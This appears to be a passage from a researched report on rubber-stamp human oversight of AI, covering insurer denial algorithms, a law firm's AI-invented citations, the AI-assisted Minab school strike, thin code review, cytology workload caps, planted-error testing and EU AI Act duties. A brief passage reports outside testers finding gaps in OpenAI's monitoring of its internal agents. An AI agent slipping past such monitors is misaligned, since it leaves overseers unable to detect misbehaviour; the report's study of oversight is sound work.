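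The health plans in a federal case against Cigna in California required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd held that Cigna couldn't read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let some claims continue, for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) and unfair competition, and dismissed others. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations make a plausible claim, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button.

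By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under their proposal, written arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would end in March 2027. The schedule puts the trial in November 2027.

There is less public evidence about UnitedHealth. Its subsidiary NaviHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict, which produced the estimate in Frances Walter's case. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their policies. Their contract claims have survived because the policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The best-documented pressure is NaviHealth's target of keeping total stays within 1% of the algorithm's projections. That target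 would also make a test based on overrides unreliable, because staff had a reason to stay close to the projections whether or not they had checked them.

UnitedHealth's Optum division says that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers, that it doesn't determine coverage and that the lawsuit has no merit, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

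The case may eventually produce better records. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to disclose documents going back to November 2017 about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations on care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also disclose what its internal AI Review Board wrote about nH Predict, which could show whether anyone ever restricted the tool. The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Other policy changes could have contributed to the rise, so it doesn't prove that doctors stopped reviewing.

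A more direct test would compare the day each patient's coverage ended with the day the algorithm projected. The two dates matched almost exactly in Walter's case, but one match proves little. If thousands of patients lost coverage within a day of the projection while their medical notes described very different recoveries, it would be hard to believe that anyone had judged each case individually.

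No trial has tested the allegations. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, reset the deadline for the patients' expert evidence on class certification to September. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence about insurance premiums.

### A law firm's court filing

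In legal work, an opponent may discover within days that a review was nominal. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion in which AI had invented or misquoted legal sources. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a rival firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the errors.

Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that its standard review process had missed errors in a US court filing, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm also told the judge it had comprehensive policies and training requirements. So the firm had rules an auditor might ask to see, but they didn't prevent the errors.

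An opinion post, *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach*, counts 42 errors in the firm's own list. If that count is right, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would have missed 42 only if the draft contained about 210. More likely, nobody looked up most of the citations, or the check caught far fewer than 80% of the errors.

The filing was an emergency motion, which suggests that the lawyers were under time pressure. Nobody has established that haste caused the failure, and the published accounts omit how long the review took. The firm then rechecked all its filings in the matter and found no other errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.

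### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American airstrike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, with two cruise missiles. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes Maven as combining satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into a single picture of the battlefield and proposing ways to carry out each strike.

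Most of what the public knows about the human review comes from anonymous sources. EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it as a target. They also said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

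Other sources told Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people and outdated information were at fault. The accounts conflict less than the headline suggests, because in both, people approved a target based on an old record. It remains disputed whether Maven's recommendation made them less likely to question it.

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But many people may have worked in parallel, and they may have approved some of the targets before the war, so nobody outside the military can work out from these figures how long a reviewer spent on the school.

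More time might not have helped. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared old satellite images with new ones, which showed added walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that US forces missed an analyst's note identifying the school because the relevant databases weren't connected. A reviewer could have spent an hour on the file and explained the approval fluently, since the record listed the site as military. The review would still have been nominal, because the reviewer could not check whether the site was a school. An auditor who asks for explanations should therefore also ask what the reviewer consulted apart from the system's data.

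Older accuracy figures for Maven add little here because they measure object recognition, whereas the mistake at Minab was in the record of what a building was for. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Reviewers of a system with that accuracy ought to override it often.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). When asked about the databases it oversees, the Defense Intelligence Agency pointed to its analysts' thoroughness. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may not have checked anything.

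A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. The public therefore has no official account of who approved the target, what they looked at or whether anyone objected. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). AI verification might catch an outdated record, but it also gives reviewers another AI output to rely on.

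### Software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on much fuller records, covering 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The average developer's merged pull requests rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, while the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

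Over the same period, human review became thinner:

| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the company now had about 310 pull requests for every 100 it used to handle. On that scale, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

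Human review shrank and the revert rate hardly moved, so the steady rate is not evidence that human review was sound. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have prevented many reverts. Reverts are also probably a weak measure. A team undoes a change only if somebody notices that it broke something and decides that undoing it is easier than repairing it. Security holes can go unnoticed for a long time, and code that nobody understands may cause trouble only when somebody has to change it.

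He and his colleagues also looked for follow-up repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. They seem right to conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, and to accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

A silent approval may still be careful, since a clear, correct change may need no comment. Some reviewers evidently engaged with the AI's work. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The company could check how careful the silent approvals were by having experienced engineers reread a random sample of the changes.

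The pressure is well documented, and the researchers don't accuse anyone of misconduct. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which at least doesn't suggest that a person has checked them.

Thin review is common in open-source software too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Some staff at AI companies admit they no longer read much of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

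AI companies also use automated systems to monitor their internal agents. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. A lack of alerts is therefore as ambiguous as a lack of overrides, unless the company also tests whether its monitor would detect a misbehaving agent.

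## Limiting workload and planting test errors

By the time records show that supervisors were reviewing cases in name only, wrong decisions have usually reached the people they affect. To prevent that harm, a deployer or regulator can limit how many cases each supervisor handles, plant known errors among the cases, pay supervisors for using their own judgement, or reduce the number of AI decisions that need a check. Workload limits already exist in US medicine, where federal rules have since the early 1990s capped how many cervical smears one person may examine in a day.

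### A daily limit on cervical smears

A cytotechnologist, or screener, examines cells on a slide under a microscope for signs of cancer. The job resembles supervising a reliable AI, since most slides are normal but a missed cancer can be fatal. In November 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988.

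The resulting regulations, published in the eCFR, limit each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, including slides examined for other laboratories. Screeners must spread those 100 slides over at least eight hours, so someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. Laboratories must not use the maximum as a performance target. The pathologist in charge must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months.

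A cap on workload lowers *c*, the cost of a check in the condition for checking, because a supervisor can no longer earn more by hurrying. If the insurer that paid 50 cents per file allowed only 80 files a day and required reviewers to stay eight hours, a reviewer who skimmed would run out of files and earn nothing extra, so the cost of a check would fall from $12 back to $6. Without the eight-hour minimum, the reviewer could skim 80 files and go home early. Even with it, the reviewer could skim them and sit idle, so a cap makes careful work possible but does not guarantee it.

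The insurer pays for the cap in staff, since 1,000 claims a day would take 12 or 13 reviewers.

The US rules also require a senior colleague to recheck at least 10% of the cases that a screener called negative, including some from higher-risk patients, before the laboratory reports results. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precursor, the laboratory must also recheck her negative slides from the previous five years.

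Rescreening a random 10% of negative slides would catch at most about 10% of the misses, so it offers little protection. It is also a slow way to measure a screener's accuracy. Suppose a screener calls 90 slides a day negative and one in 500 of those is actually abnormal. Over six months, or about 125 working days, a colleague who overlooked nothing would recheck some 1,125 slides and find about two misses.

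Under eCFR's *Title 42* (2026), screeners must also score at least 90% on a yearly ten-slide test. Anyone who fails takes a second test. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain the screener and re-examine every new slide they screen until they pass a 20-slide test. After a third failure, the screener must stop examining smears until they complete 35 hours of training and pass a retest.

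The test allows two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes each, while the workload cap allows an average of 4.8 minutes. The test can therefore identify people who lack the skill, but not skilled people who rush their daily work. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the test's main effect had been to make people better at taking it.

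### Whether the cap works

There is only indirect evidence that the cap has prevented missed cancers. Moriarty credited workload limits and reviews of old slides with improving quality since 1988. But laboratories also adopted better ways of preparing slides and began testing for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancers, so the effects are hard to separate. The figure of 100 came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

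Other countries set very different limits. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 32 slides in the UK, 25 to 50 in Italy, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada. Within the US, New York's limit is 80 cervical slides, which a laboratory may raise to 96 for accurate screeners. In August 2026 the state published draft changes that would apparently raise the limit to 100 for everyone, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026).

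The US cap also has practical weaknesses. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the legal maximum as their personal limit, which suggests that few laboratories were tailoring limits to accuracy. He told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory notice its own breach of the cap. The forms showed how many slides a person had examined, but somebody had to work out the hourly rate with a calculator. A deployer of AI can prevent such breaches fairly easily by having the software stop assigning files when a supervisor reaches the limit.

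### When a machine chooses what to look at

In 2003 the FDA approved a system that photographs each slide and picks out the areas, called fields of view, most likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener examines those areas and must examine the whole slide if anything looks suspicious. Otherwise, the screener can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest. A claims reviewer who reads the AI's summary and then decides whether to open the file is in a similar position.

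The FDA first allowed 200 slides a day on this system and later 170 on a competitor's, but laboratories counted them in different ways. In July 2010 the FDA told them to use a common scale with a maximum of 100:

| What the screener examines | Slides counted | Minutes implied |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fields the machine selected | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| The whole slide, without selected fields | 1 | 4.8 |
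| The selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 | 7.2 |

If 15 of 100 machine-assisted slides need a full examination, they use 22.5 of the day's allowance and the other 85 use 42.5, for a total of 65. Counting full examinations more heavily makes sense because they take longer. However, a suspicious slide uses three times as much of the allowance as one the screener passes, so a screener with an output target has a reason to pass it. Bredt reported complaints that the rule penalised people for finding abnormalities. An insurer that set targets and counted opened files more heavily than unopened ones would risk the same effect.

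The pathologist Tarik Elsheikh describes two studies of screeners who used machine-selected fields. In at least one, the researchers asked screeners to increase their output in three phases. As the workload rose above 100 slides a day, screeners spent less time on each field, examined fewer whole slides and missed a larger share of abnormalities. They also seemed to want stronger evidence before calling cells abnormal, as people do when targets are rare. This is good evidence that workload affects detection, though it doesn't show that 100 slides a day is safe.

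An article in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, called the FDA's limits for machine-assisted screening "extremely high". A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day on the FDA's scale, and at most seven hours of screening in an eight-hour shift. Elsheikh (2012) told a federal advisory committee that the task force also advised laboratories to examine at least 15% of slides in full. A deployer could copy the 15% rule by requiring reviewers to open the original records in a minimum share of cases, even when the AI's summary looks convincing.

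Gutierrez suggested replacing the common scale with each screener's own times, which the machine would record and update every few weeks. That would suit people who are naturally quick, but it could also reward rushing, because a screener who spent less time on each slide this month would be allowed more slides next month. Gutierrez also suggested keeping the times within a range taken from a study of 102 screeners, which would limit the problem.

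Any such scale also goes out of date. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (2026) describes a newer AI system that shows the screener a gallery of relevant cells. Regulators can't assume that checking a gallery takes as long as checking fields of view, or that screeners miss the same things in both. A limit on AI review therefore needs new timing and accuracy tests whenever the developer changes what the supervisor sees.

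### Planting errors

Workload limits give supervisors time but don't show how they use it. To find out, a deployer can add cases with known errors and count how many the supervisor catches.

Airports test baggage screeners with a technique called threat image projection. The X-ray machine's software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software shows that the item was fictitious. If not, it shows that the screener missed it. Over time, the airport can measure each screener's detection rate without bringing real weapons to the checkpoint.

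Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, examined whether these records are good enough to judge individuals. They recommended combining results from many images and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find. The object, its angle or the clutter in the bag can make some images much harder than others, so a screener with a poor score may have had difficult images. Even a reliable score measures only how well a screener finds projected threats, and real bombs are too rare in luggage to compare the score with how well the screener finds them.

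Pathologists have considered the same approach. CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* describes a proposal to insert slides with known abnormalities into screeners' routine work.

Planting errors also produces information much faster than waiting for natural ones. If an insurer plants errors in 2% of files, a reviewer who reads 80 files a day will receive 40 planted errors in 25 working days. If the reviewer catches 32, their true detection rate is probably between about 65% and 90%. With a natural error rate of one in 1,000, the same reviewer would take 500 working days to receive 40 errors, and somebody else would have to find the ones they missed.

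### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues, who proved that paying for accuracy becomes increasingly expensive as an AI improves, propose paying people to catch planted errors instead. In their scheme, the employer makes the AI's output wrong on each case with probability *ρ* (rho) and pays the worker a bonus, *b*, for each planted error they correct. The worker knows *ρ* and *b*, but not which cases contain planted errors.

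Their Theorem 4.1 states that a worker who weighs pay against effort will then put at least some minimum effort into every case. The chosen effort, *e*, satisfies

*ρ · μ(b) · q′(e) = c′(e)*

Here *μ(b)* is what the bonus is worth to the worker, *q′(e)* is how much a little more effort raises the chance of finding an error, and *c′(e)* is the burden of that extra effort on the worker. The worker increases their effort until the expected gain from trying slightly harder, on the left side, equals the extra burden on the right.

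The AI's error rate, *p*, doesn't appear in the equation. With planted errors, extra effort earns money in a share of cases that the employer chooses, not only when the AI is wrong. In the paper's simplest illustration, the detection rate equals the worker's effort, the burden is half the square of the effort, and the worker values every unit of money equally. The effort is then *ρ* × *b*, so a planting rate of 2% and a bonus of 40 units would give a detection rate of 0.8, whatever the AI's error rate.

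The same idea works for the insurance reviewer whose checks cost $6 and find 80% of errors. If the insurer plants errors in 2% of files, a bonus of 6 / (0.02 × 0.8), or $375, for each planted error caught makes checking worthwhile. A reviewer who checks every file earns the bonus on 1.6% of them, so the insurer pays an average of $6 a file. Under the flat bonus for accuracy, it would pay about $7,500 a file when one file in 1,000 has an error. A reviewer who approves everything unread earns no bonus for catching planted errors.

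This still comes to $480 a day over 80 files, which is as much as the reviewer's time is worth. The insurer could pay a lower salary to compensate, but a diligent reviewer would then earn no bonus on more than a quarter of days, just by chance. Planting errors in 10% of files would reduce the bonus to $75 and make pay steadier, but reviewers would spend a tenth of their time on fictitious decisions.

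A deployer could use job security instead of cash to motivate reviewers. If dismissal would cost a reviewer $20,000 in income, and missing a planted error raised the risk of dismissal by about two percentage points, the miss would matter as much as losing $375. The deployer would pay less in bonuses, but a frightened reviewer may start to reject sound decisions.

The theorem also doesn't make the checks worth buying. If a $6 check prevents an average of $8 of harm when the error rate is one in 10,000, it prevents only 80 cents when the rate is one in 100,000. The insurer could still get a careful check at the lower rate, but it would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

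Yin and colleagues used real data on opinion polls and proteins in their experiments, but simulated the workers who labelled the data. In some runs, these workers responded to the bonus only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected, but still made some effort. That is reassuring about errors in setting the bonus, but it is little evidence of whether real supervisors behave as the model assumes.

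### How planted errors can fail

Supervisors may recognise planted cases. An insurance reviewer might notice that fictitious claims have odd policy numbers, or hear about one from a colleague. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI errors that people later corrected, since these look exactly like natural errors. A deployer can also alter the AI's correct answers, which makes it easier to produce many test errors, but the alterations may be recognisable.

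Imperfectly disguised planted files weaken the incentive to check but don't remove it. The incentive depends on how likely the supervisor thinks it is that an ordinary-looking file is planted. If that probability falls from 2% to 1%, the bonus has to double to $750. Supervisors lose all reason to check the other files only if they can identify every planted file before checking it.

A supervisor could also collect the bonus by rejecting everything. If the insurer paid $375 for each planted error rejected, rejecting every file unread would earn $7.50 a file, while careful checking would earn $6 and cost $6 of effort. The theorem avoids this by assuming that workers either find and correct an error or leave the AI's answer alone. A deployer should therefore pay only when the supervisor identifies the mistake and gives the right decision. The deployer should also include some files it knows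 to be correct, and count wrongful rejections of those against the supervisor.

A planted error can take effect if a reviewer approves it and the software fails to withdraw it. At an airport the projected gun exists only on a screen, but an altered decision on a real claim could lead to a refusal. Suppose 50 reviewers together read 4,000 files a day, with errors planted in 2% of them. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 decisions and the reviewers catch 80% of all errors, they approve 16 planted errors and about 0.8 natural errors a day. If the software failed to withdraw even one in 20 of those planted errors, the test would do as much harm as the natural errors that reviewers miss. Using fictitious customers is safer than altering decisions about real ones.

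Finally, reviewers may learn to find only the kinds of error the test contains. A library built from old AI errors includes only those that somebody noticed. It might train reviewers to spot arithmetical mistakes and misread policies without making them better at spotting an outdated record that nobody has ever questioned. An independent audit of ordinary approved cases can reveal new kinds of error, which the deployer can then add to the library. Planting also doesn't fully solve the problem of rare targets, since an error in one case in 50 is still rare.

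### Paying for independent judgement

Deployers can also pay people to reach their own answer when they might otherwise accept the AI's. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a simple model of that choice. A person accepts the AI's answer if

*P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)*

where the two probabilities are the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* is the cost of working the answer out, *γ* is the reward for being right and *β* is the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time alone, the work costs them $6, and the reward and penalty total $60. The reviewer will accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time, even though their own judgement is better. A bonus of *λ / P(human)*, or $6.67, for each correct independent answer would remove the distortion.

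The researchers tested the idea with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
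|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed what people did, but many who chose to "solve" an image then gave the answer the AI had just shown them. Some had probably reached that answer on their own, but participants also said they chose to solve images to get the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. A deployer that pays for independent judgement should therefore collect the supervisor's answer before showing the AI's, although the heart-sound trial gives no reason to expect that this alone will improve accuracy.

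It is less clear that the targeted bonus improved decisions. Holstein and colleagues report a statistically significant gain of one percentage point, only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Chance could normally explain a difference that small between two groups of 60 people, so the result is probably significant because of how the analysis weighted the data. The gain of about seven points on images where people usually beat the AI is more promising but needs replication. The targeted group also worked more slowly and reported more mental effort. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 in the group with no bonus.

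Targeting also depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. If an insurer's AI confidently matches a claim to the wrong storm, no bonus will be available. Planted errors can test such cases.

### Slowing the AI or checking a sample

A deployer can send supervisors fewer decisions instead of changing how they work. It can slow the AI to the pace of careful review, or let most decisions take effect unchecked. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, the AI gets ten of them wrong, and a six-minute check finds 80% of errors. Suppose also that refusals make up 5% of the decisions but contain half of the errors.

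| Policy | Review time | Errors caught, on average | Working days for three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim properly | 1,000 hours | 8 | 42 |
| Check every refusal properly | 50 hours | 4 | 2 |
| Check a random 10% properly | 100 hours | 0.8 | 4 |
| Look at every claim for thirty seconds | 83 hours | unknown | 3.5 |

Checking every claim properly with three reviewers means slowing the AI to 240 decisions a day. Slowing it down is the better choice when a mistake is irreversible and waiting does little harm. A software company, for instance, could hold changes to its payment system until an engineer has time to read them. But a queue may form, and managers may shorten the checks to clear it. Delay can also harm people, such as a patient waiting for treatment. In a case like Frances Walter's, the insurer could keep paying for care until a reviewer had read the notes. The insurer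 would then pay for the delay, which would give it a good reason to hire more reviewers.

Checking a random sample suits decisions that are numerous, easy to correct and do little harm when wrong. It catches few individual errors, but it can reveal that a system has broken down. If an insurer properly checks 100 of its 1,000 claims each day, it has about an 8% chance of finding an error on a day when the AI errs once in 1,000 cases. If the error rate jumps to one in 50, the chance rises to 80%. Checking this sample takes only slightly longer than reviewing every claim for thirty seconds, and it catches more errors unless the quick reviews catch more than 8% of them.

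Sampling doesn't restore the supervisor's reason to check, because the AI is right in nearly every sampled case too. The insurer would still need to plant errors in the sample or rely on a reviewer's conscience. But it would need only 1,000 careful checks instead of 10,000, and could afford to pay for them properly.

Checking every refusal comes out best in the table, but only on the assumption that refusals contain half the errors. The insurer should test that assumption by checking a sample of payments. It could then pay approved claims at once, hold each refusal until a reviewer has read the file, limit how many files each reviewer reads a day, and plant errors among the refusals to measure how many the reviewers catch. When a storm produces more refusals than the reviewers can read within their limits, the insurer can bring in extra reviewers or pay the smaller claims without further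 review, since paying Laura's AUD 250 by mistake would cost it far less than a workload that gets reviewers used to skimming.

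## Meeting legal duties of human oversight

A deployer may decide that workload limits and planted errors cost too much, unless the law obliges it to supervise its AI properly. Two general European Union laws partly impose this duty. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible and deployers to assign suitable people to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement. Neither law specifies how long a reviewer must spend on a file.

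### Which insurance reviewers the AI Act covers

The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this covers a system that reviews life insurance applications. It doesn't cover one that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid or calculates how much to pay, even though the result may affect what people get from their insurance. The category also excludes home insurance.

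So if Laura and Frances Walter had lived in the EU, the Act's oversight duties would probably not have applied to the review of their claims. A health insurer would need human oversight when its AI helps decide whether to accept a 30-year-old as a customer, but not when it helps decide whether to keep paying for an 85-year-old's care. Walter might have been better protected if her insurer had been acting for a public authority, because Annex III also covers systems that public bodies, or firms acting for them, use to grant or deny essential benefits.

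Developers can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because the draft classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the reviewer doesn't change. A developer may claim an exemption for a system that only does narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as sorting documents. But a system that recommends a specific outcome doesn't qualify, even if a person makes the final decision. Splitting the work among several agents, as Allianz does, wouldn't help either, because the Commission would assess the agents together.

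The draft's passage on human involvement doesn't discuss reviewers who can't in practice overturn the output. It is fairly clear from the draft's general rule that they can't take a system out of the high-risk category, since even a reviewer with full powers can't. The reviewer's lack of power matters later, when a regulator assesses whether the developer and deployer have met their duties. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on those duties. Such guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

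### What the developer must make possible

Suppose a health insurer in the EU uses an AI system that reads applications and recommends accepting the applicant, refusing them or charging them more. A reviewer approves each recommendation. In one application the system mistakes a father's diabetes for the applicant's own and recommends a refusal.

Article 14 lists what the developer must enable the reviewer to do. The left column below paraphrases the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of 2026:

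| The reviewer must be able to | For the insurance application |
|---|---|
| understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | The developer explains that the system sometimes confuses relatives' illnesses with the applicant's |
| stay aware of automation bias | The training or the screen warns that people tend to accept recommendations too readily |
| interpret the output correctly | The reviewer can see which sentence in which document led to the refusal |
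| disregard, override or reverse the output | The reviewer can change the refusal to an acceptance |
| intervene or stop the system safely | The reviewer can halt it if the same mistake turns up in many files |

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a regulator may expect less for a simple tool than for a complex one. The developer can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

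Article 14 mainly governs how a system is designed. If the design allowed the reviewer to trace the diabetes to the father's record and reverse the refusal, the developer may have complied in full, even though the reviewer signed without looking.

The AI Act's provision on automation bias is especially weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on developers and so neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that a duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce. Awareness may also do little to help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants missed most of the silent defects despite a warning about the automatic check.

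### Whom the deployer must assign

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For our insurer, competence would mean knowing enough about medical risk to tell a family history from a diagnosis. Training would cover the system's typical mistakes. A reviewer who needs a manager's permission for every override arguably lacks authority. "Support" is the vaguest of the four terms and could mean anything from a helpline to a manageable caseload.

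The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A financial institution, such as an insurer, that complies with the EU's rules on its internal governance counts as having met the monitoring duty, so it may not need to monitor the AI any further.

Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. In Walter's case, the judge ruled more than a year after the denial, so logs kept for only six months could have been deleted by then. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. But the logs come from the AI system and may not show how long the reviewer had the file open or whether they opened the medical records. An insurer that wants to prove its reviewers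 were working properly would have to record their activity separately.

Until 2026 the Act also required all deployers to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that deployers now only have to take measures to support that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26(2) still sets stricter requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems.

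In the opinion column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to meet the oversight requirement or how to enforce it. The complaint about enforcement is too strong, since a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The complaint about compliance is fairer, because a regulator can easily establish that a reviewer attended a training course but has no definition of "necessary support" to compare with the reviewer's working day.

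### When the duties begin

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III. Six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council's regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would show developers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Keeping the original date would therefore have raised costs without good reason. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the arrival of the standards, but according to the law firm Paul Weiss, the final text sets fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready.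 Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

HumanXAI (2026) reports the objection that firms now have a reason to deploy systems before December 2027. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, and a single unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. An insurer could start using a system in November 2027 and might never have to meet Article 26 for it. Developers update AI often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But an insurer might delay an improvement, even one that made the system safer, to avoid the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

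The lawmakers also said they wanted to simplify the rules without reducing protection, but that is hard to accept for the 16 months of the delay. Someone wrongly refused life insurance in early 2027 will not benefit from a duty that begins that December, though the GDPR will still apply.

### When a human step is too thin

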